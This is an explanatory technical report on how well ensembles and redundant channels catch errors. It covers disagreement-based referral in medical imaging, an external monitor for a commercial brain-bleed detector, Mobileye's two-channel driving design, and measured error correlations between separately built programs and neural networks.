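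The system referred twice as many images from the second collection, which is a reasonable response to unfamiliar data, but the recommendations it still made were much less reliable. The share of its biopsy recommendations that were cancers fell from 95% to 62%. Part of this drop comes from the mix of patients, since 71% of the original images showed cancer and only 38% of the second set did. That difference alone would have lowered the figure to about 83%, so most of the drop has other causes. Sadib and colleagues had chosen a stricter policy in advance as their main test on the second collection. Under that policy, 77% of biopsy recommendations were cancers, but the system referred 84% of the images, too many to save a clinic much work.

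The study also compared disagreement with a simpler measure of doubt, the confidence of the averaged answer. On the original collection, the error rate on images not referred, averaged over all possible referral rates, was 4.5% using disagreement and 3.1% using confidence. Disagreement probably did worse because it leaves out data uncertainty, which can also lead to mistakes. Band and colleagues therefore used total uncertainty, which includes it.

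Plain confidence can be computed without an ensemble, and the average single network did nearly as well as the ensemble, with an error rate of 3.2%. The ensemble suggested no biopsy for about 5 of the 3,574 cancers, compared with about 9 for a single network. This advantage is real but small, given that the ensemble takes five times the computation.

### Monitoring a commercial brain-scan program

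Hospitals often buy programs whose inner workings they cannot inspect. If a program answers only yes or no, the hospital has no probabilities to calculate entropy from. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) built a separate ensemble to check such a program from outside. The program was a commercial detector of bleeding inside the skull, cleared for sale by the US Food and Drug Administration.

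The Ensembled Monitoring Model consists of five networks with different designs, trained on 18,370 CT scans from a public competition. Each network gives its own yes or no for a new scan, and the monitor counts how many agree with the commercial program. The program's answer stays the same, but the radiologist learns whether to have more or less confidence in it than usual.

| Networks that agree with the program | Program reports a bleed | Program reports no bleed |
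|---|---|---|
| 5 | More confidence | More confidence |
| 3 or 4 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 1 or 2 | Less confidence | Unchanged |
| 0 | Less confidence | Less confidence |

The thresholds are stricter for a "no bleed" answer, which loses confidence only if all five networks report a bleed.

Fang and colleagues tested the monitor on 2,919 scans from Stanford, 1,315 with bleeding and 1,604 without. They label their counts only as "positive" and "negative", but the counts match these totals only if the labels refer to the program's answers.

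| Program's answer | All five agreed, program right | All five agreed, program wrong | Some disagreed, program right | Some disagreed, program wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 632 | 21 | 151 | 39 |
| No bleed | 847 | 117 | 697 | 415 |
| Total | 1,479 | 138 | 848 | 454 |

The program was wrong in 35% of the cases in which at least one network disagreed with it, but in only 8.5% of the 1,617 cases in which all five agreed. Those unanimous cases still included 138 of its 592 errors (23%), most of them missed bleeds. When the program and all five networks reported no bleed, the patient had one 12% of the time, and the monitor would have signaled higher confidence to the radiologist.

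The undisputed errors mainly involved very small bleeds or features that look like bleeding, such as calcium deposits and tumours. In a subset of 281 scans radiologists had labelled in more detail, the volume of blood was the main factor behind agreement on scans with a bleed. The monitor was therefore most reassuring about bleeds that were easy to see. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that false agreement could mislead clinicians. They could not find out whether the commercial program had been trained on the same public scans as their networks, which would make shared mistakes more likely.

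These counts come from a May 2025 preprint. *npj Digital Medicine* published the study that October, and Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* gives the same headline results for the journal version, without the detailed counts. One headline result is that the monitor failed to detect a wrong answer in only 4% of cases. That is 4% of all scans, the large majority of which the program got right. Of the program's errors, 23% passed without any disagreement.

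The test set had bleeding in 45% of scans, compared with 16.7% in a recent count at the same institution. The commercial program found only about 60% of the bleeds, whereas *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (2026), which pooled 51 studies, gives an average sensitivity of 94.5%. The Stanford scans may have been harder than usual, or the program may have been weaker. Either way, another hospital should not expect the same error rates.

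### How prevalence changes the value of a flag

Fang and colleagues resampled their data to imitate settings in which 30%, 15% or 5% of scans show a bleed. They counted the monitor's "less confidence" flag as a false alarm if the program was right, and they assumed that radiologists would correct every flagged error. The table converts their percentages into approximate numbers per 1,000 scans, using the program's error rates in the test set and treating the false-alarm rates as shares of all scans.

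| Scans with a bleed | Missed bleeds flagged | Correct "no bleed" answers flagged | False reports of a bleed flagged | Correct reports of a bleed flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 23 of 121 | 11 | 8 of 26 | 9 |
| 150 | 11 of 61 | 13 | 10 of 32 | 5 |
| 50 | 4 of 20 | 14 | 11 of 36 | 1 |

The monitor's results look best when bleeds are rare and the program reports one. At 5% prevalence, only about 46% of the program's reports of a bleed would be right, and correcting the ones the monitor flags would raise this to about 63%. Fang and colleagues give the relative improvement in accuracy as 38%, the largest in the study.

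For "no bleed" answers, they conclude that the monitor is worth using only at 30% prevalence, because at lower levels the false alarms cancel out or outweigh the gain in accuracy. That comparison treats an unnecessary second look as about as bad as a missed bleed. In the bottom row, radiologists would take 14 unnecessary second looks and catch four missed bleeds, which many hospitals would probably accept. But radiologists normally read these scans anyway and might have found the four bleeds without a flag. The study did not compare radiologists' readings with and without the monitor, so the monitor's practical benefit is unknown.

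The table also shows that the monitor flags only about 19% of missed bleeds at every prevalence. All five networks agreed with the program on 22% of them, so a missed bleed was about as likely to come with a message of increased confidence as with one of decreased confidence. A looser threshold would catch more missed bleeds but also raise more false alarms.

Hospitals would need to measure how often bleeding appears in their own scans before choosing thresholds. Stanford Medicine associates the gains for "no bleed" answers with emergency departments, but in the preprint, bleeding appeared in 34.8% of inpatient scans and 6.5% of emergency scans. The monitor's performance also differed by gender, age and race, according to the policy brief *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), which urges policymakers to consider requiring vendors to provide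 such monitoring.

### Doubt about an outline

Some programs draw an outline instead of giving a yes-or-no answer, a task called segmentation. In radiotherapy, the outline of a tumour determines where the radiation goes. Sahlsten, Jaskari and colleagues (2024), in *Application of simultaneous uncertainty quantification and segmentation for oropharyngeal cancer use-case*, studied tumours of the oropharynx, the part of the throat behind the mouth. Even experts often outline these tumours differently.

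They trained five networks on scans of 224 patients, leaving out a different fifth of the patients each time, and tested the ensemble on 67 patients from another hospital. They measured quality with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the volume that two outlines share divided by the sum of their volumes. Like IoU, it runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. They counted an outline as poor if its Dice coefficient with the expert's outline was below 0.61, the average agreement between experts.

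The best of eight measures of doubt was the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the members' tumour volume estimates divided by their mean. If the five networks estimate volumes of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 cubic centimetres, the coefficient is 0.14. This is below the study's threshold of 0.20, so the system accepts the outline. If they estimate 5, 8, 10, 12 and 15, the coefficient is 0.34, and the outline goes to an expert. The measure depends only on volume, so the system would accept five outlines of equal volume even if they were in different places.

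Sahlsten and colleagues report that this measure correctly predicted the quality of the outline in 86.6% of cases. Their percentages imply that 12 of the 67 outlines were poor, and that at this threshold the system flagged four of them, missed eight and raised one false alarm. A system that never flagged anything would have been right in 82% of cases. The measure was still informative, since low variation had a correlation of 0.72 with a good outline.

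The choice of measure made a large difference. The members' average entropy, summed over the whole scan, predicted quality correctly in only 37% of cases. Sahlsten and colleagues suggest that most of the doubt in this task was model uncertainty, which average entropy does not capture. In the thyroid study, however, disagreement was the weaker measure. Ziaee and Ovens (2026) surveyed the field in *Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Image Segmentation* and concluded that no method is best in every setting.

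Disagreement may be more useful for noticing a poor image than for ranking ordinary cases. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) tested three networks on 271 brain tumour scans with artificial defects. Severe blur raised their disagreement by about 31% and severe uneven brightness by about 23%, while a single network's confidence barely changed. However, the ability to tell correct from incorrect parts of the outline did not improve, with AUROC slipping from about 0.87 to 0.86. A hospital could use a rise in disagreement to flag a problem with a scan, but a person would still need to find the mistake. Artificial blur is also only a rough substitute for a different scanner.

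### Panels of language models

Language models can diagnose a patient from a written description, and several can work as a panel. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested a panel on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. One model played all five doctors on the panel, each with a different job, such as choosing tests or arguing against the leading diagnosis. The panel could ask questions and order tests before giving its diagnosis.

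With OpenAI's o3 model, the five-role panel was right in about 80% of cases. The model alone was right in about 79%, though it ordered more expensive tests. Combining the conclusions of several panels raised accuracy to 85.5%. Practising physicians averaged 20%, but they worked without colleagues or reference tools. Because the five roles shared one set of weights, the panel was more like repeated passes through a single network than an ensemble of separately trained members, and a gap in the model's medical knowledge would affect every role.

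Models from different developers should be more diverse. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller et al., 2025) combined the diagnoses of five such models on more than 2,000 written cases. The combination outperformed single models on average, and mixed groups of physicians and models did better still, because people and models tended to make different errors.

Both studies used cases with known answers and focused on accuracy, so they provide little evidence on whether disagreement within a panel can identify patients who need a doctor's attention. The accuracy figures are also a poor guide to current systems, because language models have improved a great deal since these tests.

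### What happens after referral

A referral helps only if the clinician gets the case right. Researchers often assume that the clinician always does. *Embracing the uncertainty in human–machine collaboration to support clinical decision-making* states this assumption openly, made because the clinician's accuracy was unknown. The assumption is optimistic, since referred cases are likely to be harder than average. Sadib and colleagues are more careful. Their system sent 708 of the 3,574 thyroid cancers to a radiologist, and they count none of these as detected.

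The imaging results in this section are all retrospective; the researchers ran their systems on stored images after the patients' care. Some test sets also contain fewer patients than their image counts suggest. Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, reached about 99% accuracy on 3,205 images of blood cells, but the images came from only 16 patients. They state that the results do not demonstrate performance on prospective patients or in clinical workflows. The thyroid and throat studies made the task easier by supplying images already cropped around the nodule or tumour, which a clinic would first have to locate.

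None of these studies measured whether referral by disagreement improved patients' health. A randomised trial could do so by comparing patients whose doctors receive the flags with patients whose doctors do not. Sweden's MASAI trial suggests that such trials are feasible. It assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast screening or to screening in which a program's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. Screening with the program detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and required 44% fewer readings. But MASAI tested referral by estimated cancer risk, which can be high even when models agree, so the result does not show that referral by disagreement would work as well.

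## How much does a second model help if both fail on the same cases?

Suppose two channels detect pedestrians and each misses one in 1,000. If their misses are unrelated, the second channel misses one in 1,000 of the pedestrians the first missed, so both miss the same pedestrian only once in a million. If the same pedestrians are hard for both channels to detect, joint misses are more common, by an amount that depends on the error correlation.

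### The joint failure rate

Let p be the probability that each channel fails on a case, and let q be the probability that both fail on the same case. Score each channel 1 if it fails and 0 if it is right. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both fail, so its average is q, and the covariance of the scores is q − p². Each score has a variance of p(1 − p). With equal failure rates, the correlation r is the covariance divided by this variance:

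r = (q − p²) / [p(1 − p)],

which rearranges to

q = p² + r × p(1 − p).

The first term is the rate at which both channels would fail together if their failures were independent. The second term comes from their tendency to fail on the same cases, and it soon becomes much larger than the first as that tendency grows. The table uses p = 0.001.

| Correlation r | Joint failures per million cases | How often the second channel fails when the first has failed | Improvement over one channel |
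|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 times |
| 0.01 | 11 | 1.1% | 91 times |
| 0.1 | 101 | 10.1% | 10 times |
| 0.6 | 600 | 60% | 1.7 times |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100% | None |

Here, even a correlation of 0.01 makes joint failures 11 times as common as they would be if the two channels failed independently. Gottschalk and colleagues measured a correlation close to 0.6 between their most diverse image classifiers, and at 0.6 the second channel adds very little.

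When failures are rare, r is close to the share of one channel's failures that the other repeats. A second channel therefore cannot reduce failures by more than a factor of about 1/r, however reliable both channels are. Making each channel fail a tenth as often would cut joint failures a hundredfold if the channels failed independently, but only about elevenfold if r stayed at 0.01.

The formula applies to a system that fails only when both channels fail, such as a vehicle that brakes if either one reports a pedestrian. Under the same rule, correlation between false alarms reduces unnecessary stops, because two false alarms about the same shadow cause one stop, while false alarms at different times would cause two.

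### Why independence makes testing easier

A tester who sees no failures in N independent cases can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/N. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million cases takes about 3 million cases without a failure. If the system has two channels that fail independently, each needs a failure rate of only one in 1,000. Showing this takes about 3,700 cases without a failure per channel, or 7,400 in all. These figures use a stricter confidence level for each channel so that the conclusion about the pair holds with 95% confidence.

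*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives an example of this reasoning with much higher error rates. Two detectors on different cameras each miss 15% of vehicles, so if they fail independently, about 2% of vehicles are missed by both. If their misses had a correlation of 0.6, the figure would be 10%. The 2% figure therefore depends on test results showing that the sensors fail independently, and engineers must show this more carefully when two algorithms share an input, as the members of an ensemble usually do. With a miss rate of 15%, they can at least check the figure directly, because a few thousand labelled images would contain dozens of joint misses.

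Such a check is much harder when failures are rare, which is also when independence would save the most testing. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) accepts that redundancy can reduce the testing needed for each channel, but names shared failure modes as a main threat to that argument.

### Mobileye's two channels

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and automated driving systems, bases its case for redundancy on this arithmetic. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) sets out the company's original argument. The goal is a probability of one in a billion per hour that the vehicle causes an accident through a failure such as a sensing mistake. At that rate, an American who drives just under 300 hours a year would drive for about 3.3 million years before expecting one such accident. Testing the whole sensing system to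 this standard would take more than a billion hours of driving.

Mobileye's alternative is to build three subsystems with different technologies, test each one separately, and treat a situation as safe only if at least two of them judge it safe. Any two subsystems may fail together up to c times as often as independent ones would, where c is some modest number. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability p, a given pair misses the same danger with probability at most cp². There are three pairs, so the majority misses a danger with probability at most 3cp². Doubling this to cover false reports of danger gives a limit of 6cp². With p at one in 100,000 and c close to 1, the limit is below one in a billion, and testing takes on the order of 100,000 hours for each subsystem.

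The difficulty is that even a small correlation between the models' failures can make c large when failures are rare. By the joint failure formula, c is about 1 + r/p, so when p is one in 100,000, a correlation r of only 0.00001 doubles c. A correlation of 0.01 makes c about 1,000 and raises the limit to 600 times the target.

Mobileye expects a low c for physical reasons. Radar works well in bad weather but can fail because of irrelevant metal objects, which are unlikely to confuse a camera. In fog, heavy rain and snow, a camera may miss objects, while reflections from particles in the air may make lidar report objects that are not there. Mobileye counts misses and false reports separately, so these errors do not count as a joint failure. These are good reasons to expect a lower correlation than between two camera networks, but they do not provide a measured value.

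Mobileye later described a design with two channels, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, gives the calculation for Intel, Mobileye's parent company at the time. Each channel is allowed one safety-relevant failure per 10,000 hours. If the channels fail independently, both fail together once in 100 million hours, ten times the goal of 10 million. Weast estimates that testing 100 vehicles for a few months could demonstrate the 10,000-hour figure.

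This calculation is cautious in treating each hour as one trial, because it counts two failures in the same hour as simultaneous. But it also assumes that the channels fail independently, which understates the risk if they tend to fail together. At a correlation of 0.01, both channels would fail in the same hour about once in a million hours, ten times the target rate. The correlation would have to stay below about 0.0009 to meet the target.

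The design has advantages that do not depend on these numbers. Weast points out that a system that fuses all its sensors into one channel may not cope when mud covers a camera, because its designers built it to rely on every sensor. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes two development vehicles, one that drives on cameras alone and one that drives on radar and lidar alone. These vehicles are evidence that each channel can do the whole task, but not evidence of how often both channels fail together. Mobileye nevertheless describes the probability of missing a critical object as the product of the two channels' separate probabilities.

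In Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy*, chief executive Amnon Shashua compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same time. The comparison works for software bugs, but a network outage could leave both without service.

Mobileye also expects separate channels to make updates easier, because engineers can validate a changed channel on tens of thousands of hours of data instead of millions. This works only if the update does not make the two channels fail together more often. Retraining can introduce new errors even when it raises overall accuracy. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) report retraining a neural network that detects attacks in computer traffic. Its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it was now wrong about 784 of the 170,603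 test items that it had previously classified correctly. In a vehicle, the new errors might occur where the camera had been making up for a weakness in the lidar. Bloomfield and colleagues did not test this, but they advise developers not to assume that channels fail independently.

### The data needed at a correlation of 0.01

Gottschalk and colleagues used German road deaths in 2019 to estimate how many labelled camera frames are needed to test perception in automated vehicles. Their best case starts with one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres of human driving and one frame for every 10 metres, or 25 billion frames per accident. They multiply this by 3 to reach 95% confidence, by 10 because people will probably expect automated vehicles to be at least ten times safer than human drivers, and by 2 because perception should cause no more than half of the total risk. The result is about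 1.5 trillion frames.

The table adds the cost of labelling at their lowest estimate, about 78 cents per frame.

| What the engineer tests | Labelled frames | Labelling cost |
|---|---|---|
| One system as a whole | 1.5 trillion | €1.2 trillion |
| Two independent channels | 52 million | €40 million |
| Two channels with a correlation of 0.01 | 37 billion | €29 billion |

The whole system may fail on at most one kilometre in 5 billion. If it has two independent channels, each may fail on one kilometre in about 71,000, so they need far less data than a single system. At a correlation of 0.01 between their failures, the second channel catches only about 99% of the first one's failures, so each may fail on at most one kilometre in 50 million. That takes about 700 times as much data as independent channels need. All these figures come from rough assumptions. The worst case for a single system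 is 23,000 trillion frames.

To rely on the figure of 52 million, the engineer would first have to show that the correlation is extremely low, no higher than roughly the failure rate of one channel. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that this takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Even when two channels are completely uncorrelated, the correlation measured on N cases typically differs from zero by about 1/√N. Showing that r is below p therefore takes about

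N = z²/p²

cases, where z² is between about 3 and 14, depending on the confidence level. But p² is the failure rate that the complete system has to achieve, and testing for it directly takes between 3/p² and 9/p² cases.

A simpler argument gives the same result. A tester can learn whether the second channel repeats the first one's failures only from cases in which the first one fails. Showing that the second channel fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those cases takes about 3,000 failures of the first channel. With p = 0.001, collecting them takes about 3 million cases, the same number as a direct test. Comparing the channels' outputs does not reduce this number, because it does not reveal the cases that both miss.

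The design may still be sound, since cameras and radar may well fail together very rarely. But a developer cannot demonstrate this by testing each channel separately, so part of the safety argument has to rest on physical reasons to expect different failures and on a search for conditions in which both fail.

### Inputs that are hard for every version

Redundancy has worked well for hardware because physical parts wear out at different times, so two copies seldom fail together. Engineers hoped it would also work for software, but *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that the success of redundant hardware does not automatically carry over. Software fails because of mistakes in its design, and two copies of a program contain the same mistakes. Separate teams can write different programs for the same task, an approach called N-version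 programming, but those programs may still fail together.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, provided a mathematical explanation. Imagine all the programs that different teams might write for a task. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of these programs that would fail on it, which is a measure of the input's difficulty. Two teams working independently are like two random draws from this pool, so both of their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

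probability that one program fails: p = average of θ

probability that both programs fail: average of θ² = p² + variance of θ.

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, the probability that both programs fail together is on average higher than p², even if the teams never communicated.

Suppose each version of a pedestrian detector fails in 10% of scenes where the sun is low, which make up 1% of all scenes, and never fails in the rest. Each version then fails in one scene in 1,000. Two versions fail together in 1% × 10% × 10% of scenes, or 100 per million, compared with one per million if their failures were fully independent. The correlation between their failures is about 0.1, even though they fail independently within the low-sun scenes. Adding a third version reduces joint failures to 10 per million, compared with one per billion under full independence.

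Difficulty also varies between patients, as the very small bleeds missed by both the brain-scan program and its monitoring networks suggest.

Debugging two programs can make their remaining failures more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which testing makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. For example, if two teams fix every fault that the same tests reveal, both programs are left with only the faults those tests could not find.

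In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions developed by deliberately different methods. An input can then have one difficulty for method A and another for method B, and the probability that both versions fail is

p_A × p_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the two fail together less often than independent methods would. This is the strongest theoretical support for Mobileye's approach. Suppose the camera channel has difficulty with the 1% of scenes that have low sun, and the radar and lidar channel has difficulty with a different 1% that have large metal plates on the road. The two channels then never fail together. But if a tenth of each channel's difficult scenes are also difficult for the other, as scenes with heavy snow might be, both fail in 10 scenes per million, ten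 times the rate for independent channels.

Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, looked for this effect in solutions to three small programming puzzles. Some were old programs written by people, and others came from 14 language models. A pair failed only if both programs failed. For one puzzle, they compared pools of programs that failed one test in 100,000 on average. If failures were independent, a pair would be 100,000 times as reliable as a single program. Pairs were actually 212 times as reliable when people wrote both programs, 119 times when language models wrote both, and 407 times when one came from each.

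For another puzzle, mixed pairs in some pools failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent. On about three-quarters of that puzzle's tests, around 43% of the human programs failed, compared with only 2.5% of those from commercial models. However, the puzzles are much simpler than driving or diagnosis. Almeida and colleagues also advise caution with results from the most reliable pools, where a single kind of fault can cause most of the failures.

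### From 27 student programs to 48 written by AI

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities wrote programs from the same specification without communicating. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After passing 200 tests, the programs ran on a million random inputs. They failed together far more often than independent programs would have. Later analysis traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry.

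Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson say it tested only whether versions fail independently, not whether several versions are better than one. According to Almeida and colleagues, a later experiment by Cai and colleagues found far fewer joint failures when programmers had better training and a more stable specification. The correlation between failures therefore depends partly on how people develop the versions.

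Bloomfield and colleagues conclude from the 1986 data and thousands of programs in a software competition that adding a second, different version typically cuts the failure rate by a factor of 10 to 100. When failures are rare, the joint failure formula implies a correlation of about 0.01 to 0.1 between the two versions' failures.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using AI systems that write and test software largely on their own. They requested 69 programs, using 23 language models and three programming languages. Of these, 48 passed the 200 initial tests and were then run on a million random inputs. The programs shared many failures, but voting still helped.

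The evidence for shared failures is very strong. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most of these failures came from one mistake in geometry. The task includes checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. When the points form a long, flat triangle, the smallest circle that contains them is smaller than the circle that passes through all three, but many programs calculated the larger one. Programs by different models and in different languages made this mistake and failed on exactly the same inputs. The 200 initial tests were unlikely to reveal it, because a program that fails on about 420 inputs per million has a 92% chance of passing them all.

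To measure the value of voting, Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took each group's majority answer.

| Result on a million inputs | Single programs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 387 | 131 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

One very poor program accounts for much of the improvement in the average. It failed on 10,469 inputs, more than half of all the failures by single programs, while the other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each. Voting is very effective against a program like this because the other two programs in its group usually outvote it.

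Voting was much less effective against the shared mistake. The published counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs all failing on the same 419 inputs. A group of three would then give the wrong answer on those inputs if it contained at least two of the 18. About 31% of groups do, which implies an average of about 131 wrong answers per group, matching the measured average. Two independent programs with the same failure rate would fail together only about once in 6 million inputs.

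Voting helped on these inputs only because fewer than half of the programs made the mistake. It lowered the chance of a wrong answer from 38% for a single program to 31% for a group. If 30 of the 48 programs had made the same mistake, voting would have raised the chance from 63% to 69%. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but whether voting corrects the remaining ones would still depend on how many models share them.

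## How often do separately trained models make the same mistake?

Two neural networks can make the same mistake, just as two written programs can. Researchers have measured error correlations mostly between about 0.2 and 0.75. When failures are rare, even a correlation of 0.2 means the second network repeats about a fifth of the first one's failures.

### Small networks on small images

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of networks on two simple tasks, recognising handwritten letters and recognising ten kinds of animal and machine in photographs 32 pixels wide. The networks in each pair had the same or separate training images, the same design or designs that differed by one layer, and the same or different rules for setting their random starting weights. Changing the design or the starting rule moved the correlation between the two networks' errors by at most 0.01, while using separate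 training images lowered it by more.

| Training images | Letters: error correlation | Letters: accuracy | Photographs: error correlation | Photographs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.71 | 91% | 0.73–0.74 | 72% |
| Separate | 0.57–0.58 | 90% | 0.65–0.66 | 66% |

The lower correlation did not reduce joint failures, because the networks trained on separate images were also less accurate. By the joint failure formula, both networks were wrong on about 6.5% of the letters when they shared training images and 6.4% when they did not. On the photographs, the rate rose from about 23% with shared images to 26% with separate ones. The loss of accuracy is hard to explain, since every network reportedly trained on half of the available images.

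The researchers also sorted the test images into eight equal groups by how confident the two networks were. The error correlation was between 0.99 and 1 in the most confident group and between 0.23 and 0.45 in the least confident group.

The correlation near 1 in the most confident group rests on a small number of images, because few errors fall in that group. It is also partly a result of sorting by confidence. For only one network to fail in that group, the two would have to be very sure of different answers, which seldom happens. Label mistakes may contribute too. If a clearly written "q" is labeled "g", both networks will confidently answer "q" and be counted as wrong together. Gottschalk and colleagues did not examine how often this happened. Whatever their cause, disagreement between the networks cannot reveal these shared errors, just as it could not reveal the 23% of the brain-scan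 program's errors on which all five monitoring networks agreed with it.

These were small networks with two or three main layers, and they got many easy images wrong. Larger systems could behave differently.

### Driving and medical images

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran one camera detector and one lidar detector on the same nuScenes recordings and noted which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. Their counts make it possible to calculate the error correlation. When two channels have different failure rates p₁ and p₂, the joint failure formula becomes

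q = p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

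The camera and lidar detectors had different designs, yet their misses had an overall correlation of 0.40, partly because distant objects are harder for both to detect. Within 10 metres, where a miss is most urgent, the correlation was only 0.16, but the lidar detector still missed 28% of the objects that the camera detector missed.

The miss rates are much too high for a working vehicle. They come from single frames and include heavily hidden objects, and a slightly misplaced detection can count as a miss. Mobileye's channels could well be less correlated than this pair of research detectors.

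With a single camera image, how often two detectors are both wrong depends heavily on which two are paired. Nagao and Machida compared all 21 pairs of seven detectors in their driving simulator. Both detectors were wrong on about 15% of objects in pairs from the YOLO family, a popular series of fast detectors, and on 7% in the best mixed pair, FCOS and SSD. If the two detectors in a pair are about equally accurate, these results imply error correlations of roughly 0.7 for the YOLO pairs and 0.2 for FCOS and SSD.

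Models from different families can still make many of the same mistakes. SSD and an older YOLO model were both wrong on 16% of objects, the worst result of any pair, with an implied correlation of about 0.6 between their errors. An engineer therefore has to test the particular pair being considered.

These results are compatible with those of Gottschalk and colleagues, who changed the design by only one layer. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025), Li, Sarna and Lin made larger changes, which had a larger effect. They trained several kinds of model on the same 2,000 small photographs. Two convolutional networks, the usual type for images, made highly correlated errors, but these errors correlated only weakly with those of simpler neural networks and of models built from decision trees.

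Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements for medical images in *Different Models, Shared Failures*. They studied programs that outline polyps, part of the heart, brain tumours and two structures in the eye. They took 11 public encoders, which are pretrained networks that turn an image into a set of features, and trained a small output layer on each one four times, from different random starts. They then correlated the models' Dice scores across the test images. A high correlation means that two models tend to draw poor outlines on the same images.

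Models that shared an encoder, or used two closely related ones, had correlations of 0.87 to 0.96, depending on the task. Models with different encoders had correlations of 0.23 to 0.68.

Choi and colleagues also express shared failures as an effective size. For M models whose failures have an average correlation r, it is

M / [1 + (M − 1)r].

Four models with an average correlation of 0.5 have an effective size of 1.6. When the lowest third of all Dice scores counted as failures, groups of four models with different encoders had average effective sizes from 1.56 for polyps to 2.92 for the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The effective size is not a literal count of independent models, and because a third of all outlines count as failures, it is weak evidence about rare, severe mistakes.

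### Why separate models share mistakes

Overlapping training data is the simplest cause, since a kind of case missing from the data is missing for every member. In Sahlsten and colleagues' throat-tumour ensemble, each network was trained on all but a different fifth of the patients, so any two networks shared three-quarters of their training patients. Choi and colleagues built five networks this way to mark the optic cup, a hollow within the optic disc, using nnU-Net, a common program for outlining structures in medical images. The five had an effective size of only 1.26.

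Training sets with different images can still contain the same kinds of labelling mistake. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people relabel several public image collections. Expert reviewers estimated that the original labels omitted 41.5% of the visible objects in the driving collection KITTI and 11.1% in Cityscapes, another driving collection. Many of these objects were small, partly hidden or in areas that KITTI deliberately leaves unlabelled. For objects at least 40 pixels tall that annotators clearly recognised, the missing labels amounted to 2.4% of the original total in KITTI and 3.6% in Cityscapes.

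Training treats an unlabelled pedestrian as background and penalises detectors for reporting one. This pushes every detector trained on those labels to ignore similar pedestrians. If the test labels have the same gaps, the test will not count these misses. The counts from Penquitt and colleagues show that the labels have such gaps, but not how many detector errors the gaps cause.

Labels can also carry one model's mistakes into another. MRSegmentator, a program that outlines organs on scans, learned partly from labels that people made with help from a similar program, TotalSegmentator. Choi and colleagues tested both programs on 60 CT scans and found a correlation of 0.976 between the programs' Dice scores. Together, three models, two from MRSegmentator and one from TotalSegmentator, had an effective size of 1.07. Both programs also build on nnU-Net, so the labels may not be the only reason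 for the correlation.

A shared pretrained component limits every model built on it. If an encoder discards the faint texture at the edge of a tumour, no output layer can recover it. Using different encoders helps, but further training can remove some of the benefit. When Choi and colleagues retrained whole encoders instead of only the output layers, the correlation between models with different encoders rose from 0.31 to about 0.6 on the optic cup, probably because the retrained models had learned more from the same images and labels. The effective size of an ensemble of four models fell from 2.42 to about 1.7. On polyps, where the effective size was already low, retraining changed it very little.

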